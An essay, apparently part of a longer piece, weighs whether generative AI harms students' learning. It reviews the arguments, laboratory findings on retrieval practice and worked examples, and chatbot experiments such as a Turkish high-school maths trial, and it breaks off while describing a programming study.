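# Does generative AI undermine learning? The case for keeping it out of the process of mastery

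## The case for keeping generative AI out of learning, and how it can be tested

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in answer to a request. ChatGPT was released to the public in late 2022, and students were among its first heavy users. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, asked 15-year-olds about chatbots as part of PISA, its international test of science, mathematics and reading. Across OECD countries, 46% of students use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. About one in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily, and 14% never or almost never do, according to *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same report. In the United States, the share of middle school, high school and college students who use AI for homework rose from 48%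 to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), which draws on a survey by the research organisation RAND. In the same survey, 67% of students thought that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

Some teachers, parents and researchers conclude that students should learn without generative AI. Much of the public debate is about cheating, but the technology writer Nicholas Carr sets that aside in his essay *The Myth of Automated Learning*. He worries that AI "discourages learning", which it could do even to an honest student. Two arguments support this worry, one about practice and one about accuracy. People often treat them as one, though either could fail without the other. If a chatbot never made mistakes, the argument about accuracy would fail, but the argument about practice would be unaffected.

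### The practice argument

1. Mastery, meaning the ability to do a task reliably, without help, some time after learning it, comes only from doing the mental work oneself.
2. When a student uses generative AI for an assignment, the AI does that work.
3. Therefore generative AI prevents mastery.

Few people in education dispute the first premise in its general form. An essay on the National Education Policy Center's site argues against AI-written coursework by quoting the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Learning results from what the student does and thinks." *How does AI affect how we learn?* (2025), written by a cognitive psychologist and published by AIhub, compares the brain to a muscle and points out that a confident cyclist can ride without thinking only after many hours of thinking hard about riding. *The Unresolved Tension Between AI and Learning* (Cohen, 2025) makes the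 same point about practising scales and reviewing vocabulary, dull tasks that later allow a person to play a solo or speak a language. The scientific support for the premise comes from laboratory work on retrieval practice (recalling material from memory instead of rereading it) and desirable difficulties (conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory).

Carr illustrates the second premise with the student essay. He argues that its value lies in reading the sources critically, drawing the evidence together, forming a thesis and expressing it. The finished paper is only the teacher's means of judging whether the student did this work, and the student can throw it away once it has been marked. Generative AI supplies the paper without the student doing the work. Benjamin Riley, a long-standing critic of education technology, describes teenagers as "automating cognition" in *The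 Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), an article for the journal Education Next. He also contrasts the scale of chatbot use with that of earlier teaching software. It was difficult to get students to use that software enough, and the gains often reached only the 5% or so who used a program as its makers intended, whereas students use chatbots without being persuaded. Riley's main evidence is a June 2026 working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu on about 27,000 Chinese secondary students, many of whom used AI to do their homework and then had to sit closed-book exams.

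The second premise is the weaker one. It holds almost by definition for outsourcing, where AI produces the work that an assignment was meant to make the student do, but not obviously for a student who has tried a problem, got stuck and asks for a hint. The first premise is also somewhat loose, since a good explanation from a teacher spares the student effort too, and no one proposes to ban teachers from explaining. The think tank Bellwether, in *Productive Struggle*, accepts that students learn by working just beyond their current mastery, but doubts that all friction helps or that all ease does harm. The practice argument therefore also depends on the claim that the work students hand over is the work they needed to do. Chris Lehmann, a Philadelphia educator who mostly sides with the critics, admits on his blog Practical Theory that he does not know where proofreading by AI turns into rewriting.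 Finding out whether students hand over the essential part requires observing what they do.

### The reliability argument

1. A novice cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
2. So a reference tool for novices must be accurate enough for them to trust without checking.
3. Generative AI is less accurate than that.
4. Therefore novices should not learn from it.

The Australian educator Leon Furze calls the first step the "AI Learning Paradox". In *Expertise Not Included* (2024), he explains that a person needs to know a subject to notice when a chatbot has made something up, and that harder subjects take more knowledge to check. In a remark reproduced by the Digital Inquiry Group, Sam Wineburg, who studies how people judge online information, sees "no indication" that students have the skills to check a language model's answers. The PISA survey offers some support, since only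 46% of students in OECD countries reported both checking the credibility of their sources and trusting scientific evidence over common sense.

Chatbots' errors are awkward for a learner because they are stated with confidence. An opinion writer in Education Week (2025) cites a paper on why this happens by researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to the paper, a model that answers "I don't know" in training scores no better than one that answers wrongly, so guessing carries no penalty. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady go further in *Bullshit universities* (2025), applying Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth to everything a chatbot produces. They argue that a machine cannot vouch for a statement as a teacher can, because nobody can hold the machine responsible for it.

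They also concede that output of this kind may still be true most of the time, and that a record of reliability can justify believing it. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is about error rates, and these change from one model to the next. The second premise also needs care. Textbooks, websites, parents and classmates all make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with whatever the student would otherwise have consulted. But better accuracy alone does not solve the problem. Sparrow and Flenady cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer that is usually right as though it were always right. Their example is teachers who stop checking grades that an AI has assigned, but a student who has seen fifty good answers has at least as much reason to stop checking.

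### The opposing case

Advocates of AI in education start from the fact that individual tutoring works but most students never get any. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 that the average tutored student outscored about 98% of students in an ordinary class. Later trials have also found gains, but much smaller ones. Chatbots cost far less than human tutors and are available late at night. Salman Khan, the founder of the free teaching site Khan Academy, is the best-known promoter of the hope that software can give every student a tutor.

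Salazar-Gomez and Sarma (2025) explain in *How to Think of AI in Education*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a student's misunderstanding is best corrected at once, before the student builds on it, but that an instructor may take days or even weeks to clear it up. They also point to speech recognition and text-to-speech, which open material to students with disabilities. In some places, the alternative to AI is no school at all. Fortune (2026) reported, in a January article on a study from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that chatbots have become a "lifeline" for girls in Afghanistan, whom the authorities bar from physical schools.

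This case accepts the first premise of the practice argument, but its advocates deny that AI has to do the student's work. They distinguish a general-purpose chatbot, which gives a full answer when asked for one, from an AI tutor, which its developers have set up to teach, usually by giving hints and questions before answers. Critics reply that this idea is old. Sparrow and Flenady trace the idea of an individual teaching machine back to the 1920s, and expect that universities that buy such machines to assist teachers will end up using them to replace teachers. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) sees promise in the tools but wants them to work alongside human tutors. The dispute is over whether software can reproduce what makes tutoring effective, and whether students will accept hints when they can get the answer from another website.

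### Three versions of the conclusion

"Keep AI out of learning" can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

The strictest version of the case allows no AI at any stage of learning. Sparrow and Flenady come close to this position. They would teach students to use AI in separate study-skills units, keep it out of the rest of the university and spend the money on smaller classes. A contributor to Times Higher Education takes a similar position on most college teaching, arguing that using a chatbot is easy to learn, while reading critically or building an argument is hard. A single AI tutor that reliably left students better at working alone would refute the strictest version, at least to the extent that it rests on the practice argument.

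Others would allow AI once students have learned the basics. Heiss, in *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee?*, tells data-analysis students that language models are powerful for people who know what they are doing, and that nobody acquires that expertise without some struggle. Cohen likewise expects AI to benefit most those who have already done the hard work without it. A report that Fortune (2026) covered in February similarly contrasts professionals, who use AI for work they already know how to do, with students, for whom the situation is "fundamentally reversed". Weber, in *The Machine That Thinks for Students*, proposes graded rules for schools, based on what students at each stage of development still need to do for themselves. To test this position, researchers would have to compare beginners with more advanced students, since its supporters predict harm to beginners and little or none to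 advanced students.

The mildest version of the case rules out only AI that gives answers. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, writes in the OECD foreword to the PISA results that AI should be "a scaffold, not a crutch". An earlier OECD report, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, made the same distinction: tools that offer hints, guided questions and prompts about strategy can support durable learning. This version allows nearly everything that advocates of AI tutors want.

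Some people mix the three. Lehmann can imagine a student writing a first draft alone, having AI proofread it and then reflecting on the difference, while other assignments stay free of AI throughout.

### Why homework marks cannot settle it

Assisted performance is how well a student does while the tool is available. In *The Wrong Test*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) follows the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork in defining learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or skill that last beyond practice and carry over to new situations. Assisted performance and learning can move in opposite directions. Carr writes that with AI "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student".

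Homework marks measure assisted performance whenever the student has a chatbot at home. If a class's marks rise after ChatGPT arrives, the same rise could mean that the students learned more or that the software did more of the work. Marks can also understate learning, as when a student who struggles through the exercises alone hands in worse work but remembers more of it. To measure learning, a researcher needs an unaided test, one that students take without AI. Measuring retention, what a student can still do after days, weeks or months, requires a later unaided test.

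Even unaided tests prove little if students have chosen whether to use AI. In PISA, students who do not use AI for specific tasks such as summarising texts or drafting score about 20 points higher in science than those who do. Yet students who use it weekly to help them learn in general do about as well as non-users of similar social background. The OECD warns in its chapter against concluding that AI lowered scores, because the gaps may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it, but Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, wrote that the OECD had found AI to have "led to" lower scores. Weaker students may turn to a chatbot because they are already struggling. Frequent users also tend to come from better-off families, which would tend to raise their scores. Reading scores had also begun to fall well before the pandemic, and so before ChatGPT existed.

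### What a good test would look like

A convincing study would start by randomly assigning which students or classes get AI. With enough students, the two groups would begin with similar ability, motivation and family background, so any later difference would most likely be due to the AI. The comparison group also matters, because students may learn more from an hour with an AI tutor than from an hour alone with a worksheet, but less than from an hour with a teacher.

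The students would also have to use the tool as they ordinarily do. If a researcher supervises them and lets them ask only for hints, the results show the effect of AI under supervision, which may be very different from its effect when students work alone the night before a deadline. This requirement is in tension with the first, because the more freedom students have, the harder it is to keep the comparison group from using a free chatbot.

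Finally, everyone would take an unaided test straight after the lessons and another one weeks or months later. The first would identify students who completed the exercises but learned nothing from them. The second is necessary because students who study in an easier way can do just as well at first but forget faster. Few studies come close to this standard. Riley cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, of which only about 20 gave credible evidence of cause and effect.

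Because different studies use different tests, researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are; when scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. The size of an effect is then

effect = (average of the AI group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

Suppose the comparison group averages 60 marks on an unaided test, with an SD of 15, and the AI group averages 64. The gain is 4 ÷ 15, or about 0.27 SD. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, while a loss of the same size would move the student down to about the 39th. Effects that sound small can matter a good deal in schooling. The OECD designed the PISA scale so that one SD was about 100 points, and it equates the 20-point gap in science, roughly 0.2 SD, with about a year of school.

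## What laboratory research says about practice without help

Psychologists were comparing easy and effortful ways of studying long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, two groups study the same material, one group does more of the thinking, and the researchers test everyone afterwards. This work bears on the first premise of the practice argument, that mastery comes only from doing the mental work oneself. There is good evidence that recalling an answer, or working it out, leaves a more lasting memory than reading it. But other experiments, mostly on school mathematics, found that beginners often learn more from being shown how to solve a problem than from trying to solve it themselves.

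### Recalling and generating answers

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had 120 university students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down everything they could remember without looking at the text. Nobody corrected what they wrote. Students tested five minutes later remembered slightly more of the passage they had reread, 81% of its ideas against 75%. Students tested after two days remembered more of the passage they had recalled, 68% against 54%. Among those tested after a week, the figures were 56% and 42%.

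A second experiment, in which 180 students each studied one passage, showed a sharper contrast. The researchers gave every student four study periods, divided between reading and recall in one of three ways.

| Four study periods | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
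| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students in the bottom row read the passage about a quarter as often as those in the top row, but remembered about 50% more a week later. A single attempt at recall brought most of the benefit, and the further gain from 56% to 61% could be due to chance. Rereading produced better scores after five minutes, so a teacher who tested the class then would have recommended it.

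These results favour recalling material from memory after reading it, not learning without a source. The students were given a text about sea otters and did not have to work out the animals' habits for themselves. By the same reasoning, a student who reads a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis, shuts the laptop and writes the explanation down from memory is doing retrieval practice, while one who asks the chatbot again whenever they forget a detail is rereading.

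A related finding is that people remember words better when they produce them from what they already know than when they read them. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave some students complete word pairs such as "rapid–fast" to read aloud. Others saw only "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply a synonym. Both groups said the same words, but the students who had supplied the second word were better at recognising it later. The effect appeared in all five experiments, with rhymes and opposites as well as synonyms, and it made no difference whether students knew a memory test was coming. In the last experiment, students saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. Over five rounds, they recalled an average of 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read.

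That is a modest gain on an artificial task. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that the effect is exaggerated when the same person reads some words and generates others, partly because the two kinds of word then compete for attention. Slamecka and Graf's first experiment used separate groups and still showed the effect, so it does not depend on that design. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the effect beyond familiar words to multiplication and to learning the meanings of made-up words, which are closer to schoolwork.

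A more serious limit is that the original task was easy. In Slamecka and Graf's first experiment, students typically failed to supply the expected word only about 6% of the time, and the researchers left the failed items out of the scoring. The experiment therefore shows the value of generating an answer when a student can do so, but it provides little evidence about students who try a problem and can't produce an answer.

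### Desirable difficulties and deliberate practice

A theory by Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, accounts for the reversal in recall after a week. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), they distinguish two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how firmly the memory connects with other things a person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. Performance during practice depends entirely on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows later forgetting.

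According to the theory, the higher the retrieval strength at the time of practice, the less storage strength the practice adds, so some forgetting between sessions is useful. A student who uses a formula right after reading it gains little, because she still remembers it easily. If she has to recall it two days later, she works harder and makes more mistakes, but she gains more.

Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for conditions that have this effect. They include spreading study over several sessions, mixing topics together, varying the circumstances of practice and using tests to study. In an experiment that the Bjorks describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. A week later, those who had practised the solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one solid at a time.

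Most of these difficulties come from how practice is scheduled, not from whether help is available. A chatbot could, for example, set a student a mixed quiz every Friday. The theory's advice about looking things up bears more directly on AI. According to Bjork and Bjork, a learner who looks up an answer, or is given it, loses "a powerful learning opportunity", but only if the learner could have produced the answer from existing knowledge. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020), also by Bjork and Bjork, Similarly states that a difficulty is undesirable if the learner lacks the background to meet it, so the best level of difficulty depends on what the learner has already learned. They wrote that they often have to stress this point to teachers and designers of teaching materials.

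Research on experts gives even less support to practice entirely without help. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer used "deliberate practice" to mean activities that a teacher or coach designs to improve a learner's performance, which the learner often does alone between lessons. The task has to suit what the learner already knows, and the learner has to try to improve, repeat the task, and get immediate, informative feedback. Without adequate feedback, they wrote, "efficient learning is impossible" even for highly motivated people.

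They use baseball to show how practice differs from ordinary experience. In a three-hour game, a batter may face only five to fifteen pitches, of which perhaps one or two expose a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can face several hundred and work on that weakness throughout. Effort achieves little if the method is poor. One person who tried to memorise strings of digits by repeating them barely improved, while another who found an efficient method improved more than tenfold. Psychologists have since disputed how much of the gap between good and elite performers practice can explain, but their disagreement is about the amount of practice and does not weaken the case for feedback.

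Roediger and Karpicke's students did improve without feedback, but they had just read a correct text and recalled about 70% of it at the first attempt. A student practising algebra with a mistaken rule is in a worse position, because she can apply the rule to twenty equations and get faster at making the same mistake. Some critics cite the musician practising scales, but many musicians have a teacher who listens to them every week. Ericsson and colleagues do agree with the critics about effort. They regard deliberate practice as tiring, not enjoyable in itself, and rarely taken up spontaneously. This gives some reason to doubt that students will choose it when a chatbot offers an easier way to finish.

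### Why easy practice feels like learning

Students often misjudge which kind of practice is working. In the second experiment on retrieval practice, students rated on a seven-point scale how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read it gave an average of 4.8, and those who had mostly recalled it gave 4.0, but the second group remembered more a week later.

Bjork and Bjork attribute such errors to confusing retrieval strength with storage strength. A chapter feels familiar on a second reading, and the reader mistakes that familiarity for understanding. An answer comes to mind easily because the cue is still on the page, but the cue will be missing in the exam. Direct experience does not always correct the mistake. After one experiment on recognising painters' styles, most participants thought they had learned better from seeing each artist's paintings together,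 although most had learned better when the artists were mixed.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much students learned with how much they felt they had learned in an introductory physics course at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the lecture version, an experienced instructor explained the material fluently and solved sample problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active version, students had the same handout but first tried each problem in small groups, while the instructor walked round asking questions and offering help. The instructor then presented the same full solution as in the lecture version. The groups swapped methods for the second class.

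At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then answered twelve multiple-choice questions written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. The researchers attribute this to students mistaking the extra effort of the active class for poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture for good learning.

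The test came immediately after class, so it did not measure retention. Unlike the Harvard students, those in a similar trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who have already completed a degree and a year of medical school may be better at assessing their own learning. Survey data in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* are closer to the Harvard result, with 77% of students in classes with little group activity feeling that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. However, students were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of class, so the teaching may not fully explain the gap.

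If a fluent lecture can make undergraduates think they have learned more than they have, a chatbot's fluent explanation could easily do the same to school pupils, although none of these experiments involved a chatbot. Students' own reports are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has helped or harmed them, and that includes the worries about critical thinking in the RAND survey.

### When beginners learn more from being shown

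In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper used five experiments on algebra to challenge the assumption, then held by many mathematics educators, that the best way to learn to solve problems is to solve a lot of them. According to Matuschak's reading notes, their paper was apparently the first to propose the "worked example effect". A worked example is a problem shown with every step of its solution.

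Sweller and Cooper's first experiment compared students in Year 9, students in Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. They had learned to recognise types of problem and the steps each type requires. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners need to learn these patterns, and that searching for a solution slows them down. In the later experiments, students who studied worked examples between problems generally learned more than those who only solved problems.

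The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a small amount of information at once. A beginner who does not know the method has to search for the next step while keeping track of the goal, the current state of the equation, the difference between them and the possible moves. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe this search as a heavy load for inexperienced problem solvers. A beginner may eventually reach the answer but have no attention to spare for why the steps worked. So a student can honestly complete an assignment and learn little from it, a possibility that people who make the practice argument tend to overlook.

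The advantage of studying examples does not last. As students become more skilled, they begin to learn more from solving problems, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. A student who already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again and misses a chance to retrieve it from memory. This fits well with the research on retrieval practice, since a beginner who has never understood the method has nothing to retrieve. Sweller and Cooper's students also kept solving problems, since the examples replaced only part of their practice.

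There is also evidence for attempting a problem before being taught how to solve it. The learning scientist Manu Kapur used the term "productive failure" for this approach, in which students try a problem, usually fail, and then receive the explanation. Bjork and Bjork report that taking a test can make later study more effective even when experimenters ensure that the learner will get the answers wrong. This suggests that a failed attempt can be useful, although a simple reading of the worked-example research would predict that it wastes time. One plausible reason is that the attempt shows students what they do not know, so they notice it when the explanation comes.

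The Harvard experiment supports the same conclusion. Both groups saw identical solutions, and the crucial difference was whether students had tried the problem first. It is not a clean test of productive failure, though, because the students worked together, could ask the instructor for help and had already studied physics for eleven weeks. In both the memory experiments and the physics classes, a correct explanation or further study followed the attempt, so the results don't support leaving students to fail without any follow-up. The findings suggest that a student with a chatbot would do better to spend a few minutes on a problem before asking about it.

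### The assistance dilemma and the students who clicked through

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop and study tutoring software, named the problem of how much help to give students the "assistance dilemma". Too little help leaves a student floundering, and too much does the learning task for them. According to the *Assistance dilemma* page of LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, this question is at the heart of the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. LearnLab expects neither side to be simply right, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the student already knows.

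Researchers have tried to find the right amount of help by experiment. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* places worked examples, examples with mistakes for students to find and correct, and other teaching materials on a scale from more to less assistance. In three earlier experiments with tutoring software, students given both worked examples and tutored problems learned more efficiently than students given only tutored problems. The researchers took this as a sign that a moderate level of help works best, but they had no theory that could predict the right mixture for a new topic or student.

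Koedinger and Aleven worked with Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student's solution step by step and offer hints on request. The hints typically become more specific, and the last one, the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step. Many students went straight for it. In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren cite a 2006 study in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another, too fast for the student to have read them. Because this figure counts actions, a minority of students may have made most of these requests. Roll and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to a belief that getting the right answer means having achieved the goal. Other students avoided help they needed because they thought that only weak people ask for it.

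Getting the answer did not always prevent learning. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of students' actions to identify those who appeared to think about a bottom-out hint after seeing it. Their measure of this behaviour correlated strongly with how much students learned. These students had in effect turned the answer into a worked example by explaining it to themselves.

This is the most relevant pre-chatbot evidence on the second premise of the practice argument, that AI does the student's work. Many of the students' requests show no sign of thought, even though the software was built for teaching and made them go through several hints before giving the answer. A general-purpose chatbot can answer immediately and will attempt almost any assignment, whereas the tutoring software covered a limited range of problems. Students are unlikely to copy less under these conditions,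 but measuring how much copying lowers their scores on an unaided test requires experiments with chatbots themselves.

### One equation and four kinds of help

Suppose a 13-year-old has to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 12. She needs to see that the x terms should be together on one side. Subtracting 2x from both sides gives 3x − 3 = 12, adding 3 to both sides gives 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5. She can check this by putting 5 into the equation, where both sides come to 22. How much of this she has to do herself depends on the help she gets.

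| Mental step | No help | A hint | A worked example of a similar equation | The full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to collect the x terms | Student | Hint supplies it | Student adapts it from the example | Supplied |
| Choose what to do to both sides | Student | Student | Student adapts it from the example | Supplied |
| Carry out the algebra | Student | Student | Student | Supplied |
| Check the result | Student | Student | Student | Optional |

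How useful it is to practise without help depends on what the student already knows. If she learned the method last week and has half forgotten it, solving the equation alone is well-timed retrieval practice. If she never understood the method, she may move terms across the equals sign without changing their signs, arrive at 7x = 9 and repeat the mistake in the next ten equations. Checking her answer would expose the error, but she may not know how to check if she doesn't understand equations.

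After a hint such as "try to get the x terms on one side", the student no longer has to decide what to do first, but she still has to remember that subtracting 2x will do it and then finish the solution. This kind of hint suits a student who knows the operations but can't see where to begin, and is of little use to one who doesn't know what she is allowed to do to an equation.

A worked example might show how 7x − 4 = 3x + 8 becomes 4x − 4 = 8, then 4x = 12, then x = 3. To use it, a student has to understand why each line follows from the one before, recognise that her own equation is the same type, and repeat the steps with different numbers. A beginner can study the example instead of searching blindly for a method. After she has solved several equations this way, the example starts to hinder her, because she can copy its pattern when she ought to be recalling it.

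When a chatbot gives the full answer, it writes out every line of the solution to the equation she was supposed to solve. The explanation may be just as clear as the one in the worked example, but it leaves her no problem to solve. She would probably learn a good deal if she studied the lines, covered them and solved the equation again from memory. But nothing in the assignment makes her do that, and her teacher would see the same correct homework if she copied the lines without reading them.

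The same student may need an example on Monday, a hint on Wednesday and an equation to solve without help on Friday.

### How far the research supports the practice argument

The laboratory evidence supports the first premise if the word "only" is removed. To keep a skill, a learner has to recall it and use it without help at some stage, preferably after enough time has passed for some forgetting. A student who hands every attempt to AI misses this practice, however good the explanations she receives. But the evidence does not show that learners should go without help from the start, and much of it suggests that beginners should have help. Some effort also teaches little, such as searching for a solution when the search overloads working memory.

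The research supports the second premise only as a warning. Laboratory psychologists decide in advance what help each group will get, so their experiments cannot show what students will ask for when they choose for themselves. Records from older tutoring software do show this, and many of the requests amounted to looking for the answer. But students who stopped to think about the same answers learned from them, so the records cannot establish a premise about what AI does in general.

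The expertise reversal effect also weakens the case for the compromise of allowing AI only after students have learned the basics. Beginners gain more from explanations and examples than advanced students do, so supporters of the compromise need another reason to keep AI from beginners. They could argue that beginners are the most likely to copy or the least able to notice when a chatbot is wrong, but experiments on worked examples cannot establish either claim.

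## Experiments with ordinary chatbots, tested after the chatbot is taken away

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people practise with a chatbot and then take a test without it. Most use a general-purpose chatbot, so learners decide how much of the work to hand over. The results conflict. People who practised maths or programming with a chatbot usually did worse on the unaided test than people who had practised without one. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic did better, and an economics class allowed to use it did about as well as a class that was not.

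### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

The best-known of these experiments took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. The teacher first went over a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through practice problems by themselves. Finally, they put away their books and laptops and sat an exam in which every problem resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

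The researchers changed only the practice period. Control classes worked with their textbook and notes. Other classes also had laptops with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with much longer hidden instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes for these instructions, which also told the model to give hints but never the full solution. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions.

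| Help during practice | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Textbook, notes and GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| Textbook, notes and GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

In practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% below the control group. The control group averaged 32, so the gap was about five marks, or 0.2 SD.

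GPT Tutor removed this harm but produced no gain on the exam, even though its students had scored 127% higher than the control group while practising with it. The margin of error for the exam result runs from a loss of about 0.1 SD to a gain of slightly less than that, so any benefit was small. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" and that better tutors might do more.

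The chat records may explain why the plain chatbot did harm. GPT Base students most often just asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor students increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It made reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

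GPT Base's wrong answers might have lowered students' exam scores by teaching them faulty methods. If so, students should have lost the most marks on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot usually got wrong through bad reasoning, but the researchers found no sign of this. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered students' marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students should be able to spot bad arithmetic. Both results suggest that students copied answers without reading them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always answered correctly was about 3.5 marks, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

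The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Like the Harvard students who preferred the fluent lecture, they seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the practice went. Both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

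The experiment covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were new. The exam came directly after practice, so it did not measure retention.

### Fractions and reading with an accurate chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 US adults through an online research platform. In the first of three experiments, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 73%. The AI group skipped 20% of these problems, and the control group skipped 11%.

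The researchers point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.19 SD, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, puts the loss across the whole series at about 0.42 SD, more than twice what the better-designed fractions experiment found.

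The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. In it, 201 people worked through five questions with or without AI, then three more unaided. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, a gap of 0.42 SD. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Two of the three experiments therefore clearly support the claim about persistence in the paper's title.

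All these people had learned to read and to add fractions years earlier, so the experiments are weak evidence about learning something new. The control group may have done better because they had just warmed up on a dozen problems. The AI group may also have lost interest when the AI was taken away. They earned the same fee whatever they answered, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas a pupil in an exam has a reason to keep trying. In Turkey, however, the exam counted towards students' grades and the GPT Base group still did worse.

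The results help separate the practice argument from the reliability argument. GPT-5 had the right answer to every fraction problem, so misinformation cannot explain the loss.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. These differences may reflect how skilled people already were, so they don't show that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, who also had no AI. Ignoring a chatbot can hardly have improved their arithmetic, so people who are good at fractions were probably more likely to ignore it. The same problem affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human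 Skill Development* (2026), in which people chose for themselves whether to ask for AI help. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who had used the Python programming language for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested them on understanding Trio's concepts, working out what code does and finding errors.

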